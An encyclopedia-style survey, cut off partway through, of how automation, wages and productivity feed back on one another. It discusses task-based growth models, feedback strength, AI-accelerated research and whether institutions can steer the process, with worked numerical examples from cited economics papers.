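# Whether human institutions can steer self-accelerating, automation-driven productivity growth

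## How productivity, wages and automation feed back on one another

Automation shifts tasks from people to machines, including software. It usually raises productivity, the output from a given amount of work, which then changes what workers earn, what machines cost and how much money there is to build more of them. Those changes affect what firms automate next, creating a feedback loop. Economists disagree about whether governments, firms and workers can guide these loops. Artificial intelligence (AI) has sharpened the disagreement because companies now use AI in the research that produces better AI.

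There has been no runaway growth so far. US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, has been less steady. It fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official US figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). The paper lists technology as one possible cause, along with globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change.

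### The task model and the automation rule

In most of the theory, output comes from combining many tasks, each a unit of work that people or machines can do. A job usually consists of several tasks. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) gives the example of a taxi driver, who drives, makes arrangements with passengers and collects fares. If a self-driving car takes over the driving, the driver may lose the job even though they can still do the other tasks.

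Nakamura and Zeira credit the first model of this type to Champernowne in 1961. Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) was an early paper to set out the idea within a full theory of growth. It deals with inventions that save labour but need more capital. Zeira found that only countries with high productivity adopt such inventions, because wages elsewhere are too low to make the machines worth their price, and that adoption then widens the gap between those countries and the rest.

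Under the automation rule, a firm automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. Suppose an insurer's clerk costs $30 an hour and handles ten claims, or $3 per claim, while a machine costs $40 an hour and handles twenty, or $2 per claim. The insurer buys the machine. If clerks earned $18 an hour, each claim would cost $1.80 by hand, and the insurer would keep the clerks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) state the rule formally in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In slightly different notation, if an hour of labour costs *w* and completes *a* units of the task, and an hour of machine time costs *r* and completes *b* units, the firm uses the machine when *r*/*b* ≤ *w*/*a*.

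Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than a worker, which may be years after a machine could first do the task. A wage rise, a cheaper machine, a tax or a subsidy can change the decision without any new invention. If institutions can steer automation, changing these costs is one way to do it.

Jones and Tonetti point out that a gradual switch from workers to machines adds nothing to productivity by itself, because the two cost the same at the moment of switching. The gain comes later, as the machines improve quickly at their new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The exact figure is tentative, because they worked out which tasks firms had automated by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", and they label the draft preliminary. They also assume that a task never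 goes back from machines to people, which is convenient for data spanning decades but rules out any reversal of automation from the start.

These models differ most on how easily one task can substitute for another. Nakamura and Zeira's model requires tasks to be fairly good substitutes, since otherwise producers would not adopt every new task. Jones and Tonetti assume the opposite, that tasks are "weak links", so the scarcest one limits total output. Much of the later disagreement about speed comes from this difference in assumptions.

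### Why automation can raise or lower wages

Automation has two opposing effects on wages. When a machine takes over a task, demand falls for the people who did it, which economists call the displacement effect. The machine also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for work in the remaining tasks. This is called the productivity effect. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that wages fall when the displacement effect is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* made this account standard, add that new tasks, which people at first do better than machines, push labour demand back up.

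By definition, the average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Suppose output is $100 an hour and workers receive 60% of it, or $60. If automation cuts their share to 57% but raises output to $110 an hour, the wage rises to $62.70. If output rises only to $103, the wage falls to $58.71. The second case is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, in which machines are just good enough to replace workers but raise productivity little.

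A falling labour share on its own is poor evidence that automation has hurt the average worker. Autor and Kausik estimate that a lower share would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they examined. Their result assumes competitive markets, however, and would not hold where the share falls because firms have gained market power. Average wages can also rise while some groups of workers lose badly.

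### Four loops

The first loop, described in *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira, 2005), is between wages and automation. High wages make machines worth buying, and the machines increase the supply of whatever they produce. This makes labour in the other tasks more valuable, so wages there rise and more expensive machines become worth buying. Industrialisation may stop partway or never begin if the economy starts out too unproductive or monopolists hold wages down. Under the automation rule, automation can also slow itself, because the next machine is harder to justify when automation lowers wages.

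Zeira assumed that inventing a machine costs nothing and that one appears as soon as firms would buy it, mainly to set his model apart from theories in which research and development drive growth. The loop from technology to research replaces that assumption. Better technology makes research more productive, which leads to further improvements in technology. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. In the AI version described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems that become better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. A shortage of computing power for experiments or data for training could slow this process. Faster AI research would also not necessarily mean faster economic growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff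 and colleagues, 2026) allows for AI that gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere lags.

Another loop runs through investment, as machines produce output and part of that output pays for more machines. Ordinarily, returns diminish because each extra machine has fewer workers to go with it. That limit would weaken if machines could do all the work, including making more machines, a case that Trammell and Korinek (2023) review in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly under way already within individual AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys chips and data.

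Even in a heavily automated economy, wages matter because workers' savings help finance investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which further automation can be financed without those savings. Breakaway is a financial threshold, and an economy could cross it while people still had jobs. Total labour income might rise or fall afterwards.

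In the remaining loop, labour's value affects political power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Workers can strike, and their wages fund taxes and consumer spending. As machines replace workers, that leverage shrinks, while the firms that own the machines gain money to influence policy. Policy then favours more automation, and labour's value falls again. To replace the power to withhold work once people lose it, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving every citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that person could activate or lease out.

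Direct evidence for this political loop is scarce, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen a society that does without human labour. The nearest comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, argues that such states have little reason to look after citizens whose work they do not need. But Autor and Kausik describe Norway as a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund which plausibly benefits most of its people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so it may matter a good deal whether democracy or oil wealth comes first. *Position* reaches a similar practical conclusion, that governments should introduce the tax before they lose their incentive to pass it.

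### Feedback strength

A feedback loop produces runaway growth only if it is strong enough. Economists measure its strength with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Here, it is the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements when the level of technology rises by 1%, with outside inputs such as the number of human researchers held fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes, below one, at one and above one. The reasoning takes a line of arithmetic. The growth rate of technology is the flow of improvements divided by the level already reached. If the level doubles and the flow doubles with it, the growth rate stays where it was. If the flow less than doubles, growth slows. With a constant strength *s*, each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*s* − 1). Starting from growth of 3% a year:

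| Feedback strength | Growth after technology doubles once | Growth after it doubles twice | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2.1% | 1.5% | Growth fades |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | about 3.4% | about 4.0% | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Self-sustaining acceleration is growth that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. Ordinary industries do not show it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the feedback is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, and that steady progress there has needed an ever larger research effort.

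Several feedback loops can together make growth accelerate even if none is strong enough to do so alone. In the simplest AI model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop's strength is the product of the effects along it, and growth accelerates if the loops' strengths add up to more than one. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the flow of further improvements by 0.3%. Suppose it also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises the flow by 0.8%. The loop through capability then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total is 0.7, so growth fades. If the 0.8 were 1.6 instead, the total would be 1.1. The crossing is easy to miss because nothing dramatic needs to happen when the total passes one. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI has not reached that point yet.

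The regime also doesn't determine the timing. With a constant strength of 1.2 and growth that starts at 3%, the equation takes about 167 years to reach infinity, and growth takes more than a century to reach 10%. With the same strength and a technology that starts out tripling every year, the equation reaches infinity in about four and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues cite tripling every year as one estimate of progress in AI training algorithms. For an institution that needs two years to pass a law, this difference in timing matters more than the fact that the strength is above one in both cases.

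Explosive growth, in the strict sense, means that a model reaches infinite output or capability in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and expects some limit to take over before that point. He also shows that growth can accelerate without being explosive in this sense. If feedback strength stays above one but falls towards it as technology advances, growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at any date. Ord adds that a true explosion requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, whereas building and testing a new system takes time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive" more broadly, for any growth faster than exponential.

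The strength of the feedback may also change over time. AI may speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check, until the slower parts limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. A few years of acceleration would not prove that it will last, but they might be enough to cause serious trouble.

### Steering and control

Institutions steer automation when they deliberately change its pace, its direction, or who receives the gains. To control the pace, Ord mentions monthly limits on how much AI capability may rise and enforced pauses at set levels. Direction means which tasks machines take on and whether they replace workers or assist them. For example, a hospital can buy software that reads scans in place of a radiologist or software that helps the radiologist read them. Tools for distributing income and ownership include public wealth funds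 and the tax on AI services, with rebates, that *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests.

An automation tax can slow automation or only redistribute its gains, depending on the rate. In the insurer example, a machine handles a claim for $2 and a clerk for $3. A tax of $1.20 a claim raises the machine's cost to $3.20, so the clerk keeps the work. With a tax of 50 cents, the insurer still uses the machine, and the government raises money it can hand out. A government that wants the same tax to protect jobs and raise revenue has to trade one against the other. Existing rules often favor automation instead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, with few equivalents for AI.

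As a working definition, control means that an accountable body can still change the pace, direction or distribution of automation without doing itself intolerable harm. A company or ruler that answers to no one is not accountable, even if it can steer automation. A government that could halt automation only by bankrupting itself does not have control either. Institutions can also keep control in one respect and lose it in another. A small country, for example, may have no say over how fast AI improves but still be able to tax the profits earned within its borders. The strength of the feedback does not by itself determine whether institutions have control. They might cope with a slow acceleration, and they could lose control of distribution even if growth stayed at an ordinary 2%.

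Writers on the subject fall roughly into five camps. Some economists expect wages and new tasks to keep automation in check, since firms have less reason to automate when labour is cheap, and new kinds of work keep people in demand. Others expect the tasks that are hardest to automate to slow growth long enough for institutions to adapt. A more worried group thinks automated research could improve technology faster than any legislature or regulator can respond. Advocates of public policy believe taxes, subsidies and rules can redirect automation, provided governments act while they still have the means and the motive. The most pessimistic believe that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors, and that institutions that no longer need workers will eventually stop serving them.

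## The view that wages and new tasks keep automation in check

Some economists argue that automation slows itself down by making labour cheaper relative to what it produces, which reduces the incentive to automate further and increases the incentive to invent new kinds of human work. They think this helps explain why employment kept growing despite long-standing fears that machines would leave people without work. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote in 1965 that machines were gradually making human labour redundant, and the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that engines had replaced. If automation does limit itself in this way, institutions have much less to steer.

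### How cheaper labour slows automation

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) turned this argument into a full model of growth. Tasks in the model range from simple to complex. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, while inventors add new, more complex tasks in which people start with an advantage. Firms direct research towards automation or new tasks, depending on which is more profitable.

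Suppose a run of inventions lets machines take over many tasks at once. Output per hour rises from $100 to $110, while the hourly wage rises only from $60 to $62. Labour now costs about $56 for every $100 of output instead of $60. A machine that replaces this cheaper labour saves less than before, and a new product that needs people to make it earns more. Researchers therefore shift from automating tasks to creating new ones, demand for labour recovers, and the labour share climbs back. This can happen even while wages are rising, as long as they rise more slowly than productivity.

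The economy then settles on a balanced growth path, along which automation and new tasks advance together and the labour share holds steady. The level at which the labour share settles depends on what set off the burst of automation. In a 2018 brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that employment and the labour share return to their old levels after a chance cluster of inventions. If automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks, both stop falling but settle at lower levels.

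No such balance exists if the long-run rental rate of capital, which is the cost of using a machine for a given time, is low enough relative to the wage. Machines then end up doing every task. A fall in wages discourages automation only where it lets workers compete with the machine on cost. If a machine does a job for $2 an hour, it is still cheaper than a worker whose pay falls from $20 to $15.

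Acemoglu and Restrepo caution in their MIT IDE brief that nothing forces new tasks to arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. The conditions for stability are also stricter when each new technology wipes out the profits of an older one. Schools that fail to teach the skills for new tasks could block the recovery in labour demand. Inequality rises when automation speeds up and rises again when new tasks arrive, because new tasks favour skilled workers until the work becomes standardised enough for less skilled people to do it.

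As evidence that new work can appear on a large scale, they link roughly 60% of the 50 million or so jobs that the United States added between 1980 and 2015 to the faster growth of occupations with new job titles. The figure doesn't test the mechanism, because new occupations can also appear when customers grow richer or science opens a new field, regardless of the cost of labour.

### Why firms still automate too much

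A stable economy can still have excess automation, meaning more than is best for society. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine considers the wage it would save, while society saves the worker's time, which is worth whatever the worker would otherwise do with it. Economists call this value the opportunity cost of labour. Wages are often higher than this, for instance because workers bargain for a share of profits or firms pay extra to keep good staff.

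Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and, if laid off, would find work worth $12 an hour. A machine does the same job for $15. The firm saves $5 an hour by switching, but society loses $3 an hour because it spends $15 on the machine to free up time worth $12. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that this bias toward too much automation persists on the stable path, because firms respond to the wage rather than to the lower opportunity cost of labor. A tax on automation could in principle correct it.

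The self-correcting loop is therefore only partly reassuring, because it can prevent machines from taking over everything and still leave many people out of jobs they should have kept.

### How growth pushes wages back up

*The Rise of the Machines* (Hémous and Olsen, 2022) also combines automation with the creation of new products, but in its model growth itself leads to automation. Workers are either high-skill or low-skill, and machines replace only low-skill workers. High-skill workers can make existing products, invent new ones or work out how to automate production. Firms use human labour to make every new product at first, because unfamiliar problems require flexibility. They may automate production later, and they never reverse the change.

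Whether automation is worth the effort depends mainly on the low-skill wage. When that wage is close to zero, an automated firm earns hardly more than an ordinary one. New products raise demand for all workers, so wages rise as the economy grows, and the extra profit from automation rises with them. Eventually firms put substantial effort into automating, even without a sudden breakthrough in technology.

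Hémous and Olsen describe three phases. At first, low-skill labour is so cheap that firms automate little. High-skill and low-skill wages grow at about the same rate, and the labour share barely changes. Then automation increases rapidly. High-skill wages grow faster than low-skill wages, which may fall for a while, and the labour share falls. In the last phase, the automated share of products levels off below 100%, because new products keep arriving while firms automate the older ones. Low-skill wages grow again, but permanently more slowly than high-skill wages and output.

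The recovery of low-skill wages in the last phase depends on the basic model's assumption that machines cost as much to make as consumer goods do. The stock of machines keeps growing while the number of low-skill workers stays fixed, and machines are an imperfect substitute for those workers across the whole economy. Low-skill workers therefore become scarcer relative to machines, and their pay rises. If machines instead keep getting cheaper relative to other goods, low-skill wages can fall even in the long run, though they need not. Acemoglu and Restrepo's condition for full automation also depends on cheap machines, so both models are vulnerable on this point.

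To test the story against US data, Hémous and Olsen fitted an extended model to the years 1963 to 2012, counting college-educated workers as high-skill. In the fitted model, firms had automated only 2.5% of products in 1963. The share reached 20% by 1986 and 64% by 2012, and it is still rising toward 92%. Pay for low-skill labour, including benefits and employers' contributions, grows 70% over the fifty years. That is consistent with flat take-home pay, because benefits and contributions made up a growing share of what employers spent. With their reported estimates, the long-run formula implies that low-skill wages grow about four-fifths as fast as output. If output grew 2% a year, low-skill wages would fall about 18% behind it over fifty years.

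The model fits the data fairly well, but that doesn't prove it is right. Thirteen adjustable parameters are a lot for a handful of smooth trends, and the labour share falls by 8.7 percentage points in the model, compared with 6.6 in the data. But fitting only the first thirty years gives almost the same parameters and predicts the later years well. A version in which the automated share of products never changes fits much worse, because it cannot produce a long flat stretch in the pay gap between graduates and others followed by a steep rise.

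The two models also differ on how automation affects new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect a burst of automation to encourage them. Hémous and Olsen find that the invention of new products slows once automation takes off, because automation research draws away skilled people and a new product made by hand earns little against automated competitors. In their model, firms eventually create new products largely because they expect to automate them later. If Hémous and Olsen are closer to the truth, new tasks offset automation less than the hopeful view requires.

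### A small example

In one model, higher wages lead to automation, while in the other, automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation. Both can happen in the same economy, one after the other.

Suppose a machine can do a task for 10 and a worker can do it for 8, so firms employ workers. Growth then raises the wage to 12, and firms buy the machine. The displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere, which pushes the wage down to 9. Someone then invents a machine that does a second task for 9.5. Firms would have bought it when the wage was 12, but at 9 they keep employing people for that task.

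Hémous and Olsen's model explains the rise to 12, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's explains why the second machine goes unsold. If new products later lift the wage to 9.8, firms will buy that machine. The correction will then have delayed automating the second task, and workers will have earned less in the meantime.

When the wage in the example is 9, a firm that owns a machine costing 10 will still run it, because it has already paid most of that cost. A firm that rents by the hour would go back to people as soon as the wage dropped below 10. If all machines were rented, displaced workers would find jobs again at just under 10, and the wage would stop falling there.

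Institutions also affect the outcome. If a minimum wage or a union contract had held pay at 12, workers who kept their jobs would have been better off, but firms would have bought the second machine immediately. The correction works by making labour cheaper, so a government that protects pay also weakens this check on automation. How much that matters depends on how strongly real firms respond to wages. Patent research that Hémous and Olsen cite links higher low-skill pay to more automation inventions.

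The example also shows how the brake could fail. If the second machine cost 4 instead of 9.5, the wage would have to fall below 4 to keep the work with people. New tasks would then have to provide nearly all the support for wages.

### If machines can do the new tasks too

Defenders of the hopeful view say that people differ from Leontief's horses because they can move into new and more complex work. But machines might be able to do that work too.

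Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. Prompt engineers decide what output they want, write a request, read the result and judge whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed. A machine that had mastered the basic operations could therefore do a new job as soon as it appeared.

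In Hémous and Olsen's model, the long-run share of products not yet automated is *g*/(*a* + *g*), where *g* is the yearly growth rate of the number of products and *a* is the yearly rate at which firms automate the products still made without machines. With *g* at 2% and *a* at 23%, the share is 8%, which matches their long-run estimate. If AI made automation ten times faster, the share would drop below 1%, and holding it at 8% would require the number of products to grow 20% a year. New tasks keep supporting low-skill work only if they take a while to automate.

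Korinek and Suh model what happens to wages as machines approach full automation, when AI can do every task that people can (usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can handle rises steadily. They also treat tasks as weak links, which benefits workers up to a point, because machines make the automated tasks plentiful and labour becomes scarce by comparison.

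Labour stays scarce only if there are enough machines to go round. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K*/*L* the number of machines per worker, where one machine does as much as one person. Workers earn more than machines as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Machines do the automated tasks, and workers move into the rest. Once there are as many workers per remaining task as machines per automated task, labour is no longer scarce, and some workers return to tasks that machines can also do. With one machine per worker, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten per worker, when they can do 10/11, or about 91%.

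Wages can fall suddenly near this threshold. In a calculation by Korinek and Suh with ten machines per worker and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another, wages climb faster and faster until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. A government watching wages in that economy would see them growing fastest shortly before they collapsed.

Over time, the result depends on whether automation outpaces investment, because investment in new machines makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, two of which include AGI. They took the dates for those two from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

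| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | They rise almost in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything, after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything, after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
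| Bout of automation | A great deal very quickly, but a long tail of tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

By "collapse" they mean a fall in wages to what a machine earns. With their starting values, their wage equation gives an initial wage of about 1.4 and a floor of 0.5, so workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay. In the baseline AGI scenario, total output grows 18% a year after the collapse. The model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so its income rises sharply even as its wages fall. Real households that own little capital would mostly see the fall in wages.

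An endless supply of hard tasks isn't enough to protect workers if machines take over those tasks too fast. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth as long as machines take over no more than 9% of the remaining human tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation makes them grow more slowly. Above 18%, they collapse to the floor. These thresholds depend on a calibration in which capital can grow 18% a year, far faster than in any rich country today, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for real economies. If capital couldn't grow as fast, wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation.

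Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that investment cannot increase, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. The fixed resource eventually limits what investment can add, and automation outpaces it. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the return on everything, including labour.

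### Where wages settle once AI can do everything

Restrepo, who co-wrote the 2018 model of self-correction, later modeled what happens if AI can do all economically valuable work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may stay with people permanently.

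In this account, workers would keep much of today's work because computing power is worth more elsewhere. In an article on Restrepo's paper, Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that AI may never take over much of this work, and that computing power may go to bottlenecks such as reducing existential risks. Machines could do a receptionist's work, for example, but using them for it would waste computing power.

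The wage follows from the same reasoning. In slides on the model, Restrepo converts human labour and computing power into a common unit, using the rate at which one replaces the other, and adds them up. Suppose it takes 100 units of computing power to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each unit could earn 20 cents doing something else. Replacing the bookkeeper for an hour then costs $20, so no firm would pay the bookkeeper $25. If bookkeepers charged $15, firms would hire them to free up computing power worth $20, and competition for them would push their pay up to $20.

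Korinek and Suh's collapsed wage follows the same logic, with one machine doing the work of one worker. But the $20 could be more or less than the bookkeeper earned before. If software improves so that 50 units are enough, the figure halves to $10 unless the value of computing power doubles. Workers would want computing power to stay valuable and their work to keep requiring a lot of it to imitate, but they would have little influence over either.

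Restrepo finds, however, that labour's share of income falls to zero as computing power grows, even though people may still have jobs. Once output is the sum of what people and computers do, labour gets half the income if computers do as much work as everyone combined, and 1% if they do 99 times as much. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call the predictions striking, and note that they concern a world with AGI and abundant computing power. The predictions don't cover how wages would behave during the transition to that world.

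### The reply to the objection

Defenders of the hopeful view can answer that Korinek and Suh's model leaves out the disputed mechanism, the effect of wages on research. In that model, the range of tasks that machines can do grows at a fixed pace whatever happens to wages. Low wages can lead firms to use workers again for some of those tasks, but they cannot redirect research. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, falling wages can redirect research, which would slow the inventions that cause wages to collapse.

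That answer is strongest for machines built for a single job. The maker of a fruit-picking robot has good reason to care what fruit pickers earn. The answer is weaker for general AI systems, whose developers can hope to sell to hundreds of occupations at once, so a fall in bookkeepers' pay would hardly change their plans. Wages might still influence which firms adopt AI but have little effect on how fast it improves.

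Even if new jobs only recombine old operations, a machine that can carry out every step of a new job may still do the whole job badly until people have worked out what the job requires. Hémous and Olsen assume such a delay by having every new product start out with human labour. How long the delay lasts is an empirical question, and the delay could well shrink as AI gets better at unfamiliar problems.

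People can also steer automation by slowing it or by keeping some jobs for themselves. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible. They also find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could benefit workers considerably, though society would give up a larger fraction of its output each year.

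The reply is more convincing about jobs than about the labour share. Firms will go on hiring people wherever they cost less than machines, which could mean a great many people if computing power has better uses. But under Restrepo's result, everyone could have a job while almost all income goes to the owners of computers.

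## The view that hard-to-automate tasks give institutions time

Restrepo's result describes an economy that has already automated all its essential work. Some economists think getting there would take a long time because output is limited by the tasks that machines still do badly. Machines that excel at other tasks add little to output until the hard tasks improve too. If these economists are right, even very capable AI will change the economy over decades, and governments may have time to adapt.

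### How one slow task limits output

Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks, design and construction. Each starts at a level of 1, and so does output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can use more of one task in place of the other. If it is 0.5, output is

2 / (1/*design* + 1/*construction*).

If software makes design ten times as productive, output rises from 1 to about 1.8. Even if design becomes unlimited, output rises only to 2, because people still have to put up the buildings. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the tenfold improvement would raise output to about 4.3, and there would be no ceiling, because tasks are weak links only when the elasticity is below one.

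The task that becomes plentiful also earns a smaller share of income. After the tenfold improvement, design's share falls from 50% to 9%. Something similar has happened to information technology. Jones and Tonetti report that its share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now much more widely used. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected with an elasticity below one.

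They also work out how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, and the elasticity is *σ*, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | GDP gain if *σ* = 0.3 | If *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
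| Cognitive work (taken as a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The answer for software is small whichever elasticity is right, but the answer for cognitive work depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Other studies they cite find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all these estimates as upper limits, because firms in the data could also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

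The version of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026 makes a similar calculation. According to the journal's managing editor in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), it assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs and finds that replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19%. The formula above gives the same figure with an elasticity of 0.2.

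### What automation contributed in the past

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which treats AI as the latest form of automation. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that automating research could in principle send growth to infinity, but that sectors which are hard to improve would hold it back. Their model takes the pace of automation as given and assumes that machines never get better at the tasks they have taken over. Jones and Tonetti dropped both assumptions and looked for data.

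They wanted to explain the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more workers and more capital do not account for. In US private business it averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Their main equation splits it in two:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement).

The baseline is people's improvement at their tasks plus a remainder, such as better product quality. With a baseline of −0.1%, a capital share of 0.35 and a gap of 3.6 percentage points, the total is roughly the observed 1.2%. So nearly all the growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

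The low baseline follows from how Jones and Tonetti treat labour. Measured in the usual way, labour's productivity grew 2.3% a year. But automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes them look more productive even if nobody has become better at anything. Jones and Tonetti attribute about 2.4 points a year to this concentration, so the contribution from everything else is slightly negative.

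That calculation depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do, so firms start where labour is expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If firms had mostly automated tasks that used little labour, automation would explain less of the growth.

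The calculation also needs the share of tasks that machines do, which no official statistic records. Jones and Tonetti judged that having research assistants search the historical literature would be a major undertaking, so they used Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool, instead. They had it list tasks that are essential to each sector and that people could in principle do, then estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. It estimated that machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

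In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the "weak link" in their results, and their March robustness check supports that description. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could be as high as 1.1%. Automation might then explain hardly any of the growth.

Jones and Tonetti's best-known result comes from a thought experiment in which firms automate no new tasks after 1950. Machines keep improving at the tasks they already do, but those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and further improvement barely matters. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. With an elasticity of 0.1, the figure is 57%. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the halved automation rate. They also assume that machines would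 have improved just as fast with automation frozen, although researchers would presumably have changed what they worked on.

If the 87% is even roughly right, a government that permanently stopped new automation would give up most of its productivity growth. In the same model, a pause of a year or two would barely reduce measured growth, because the loss starts at zero and builds up as the frozen set of tasks becomes less important.

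### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They ran the model in two ways. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The March 2026 version, which they still call preliminary, gives these results:

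| | AI continues the historical pattern | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the first case, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that, growth explodes if machines take over everything, but if people keep some essential tasks, it eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

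They also calculate an index of how strongly growth feeds on itself, which rises above one exactly when feedback strength does. The index is for a middle path, on which the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. It is 2.06 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, and 0.95 if AI continues the historical pattern. On this path, 0.95 is too low for an explosion, but it still implies long-run growth of 19% a year, which the economy approaches very slowly. In the January draft the historical index was above one, so the path's long-run outcome changed from explosive to non-explosive by March, while the forecast for 2060 fell only from 19% above trend to 13%.

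The fast case has changed more. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a scenario in which growth reaches 13%, named "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the long run of rapid improvement in computer chips. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

### From slow growth to time for institutions

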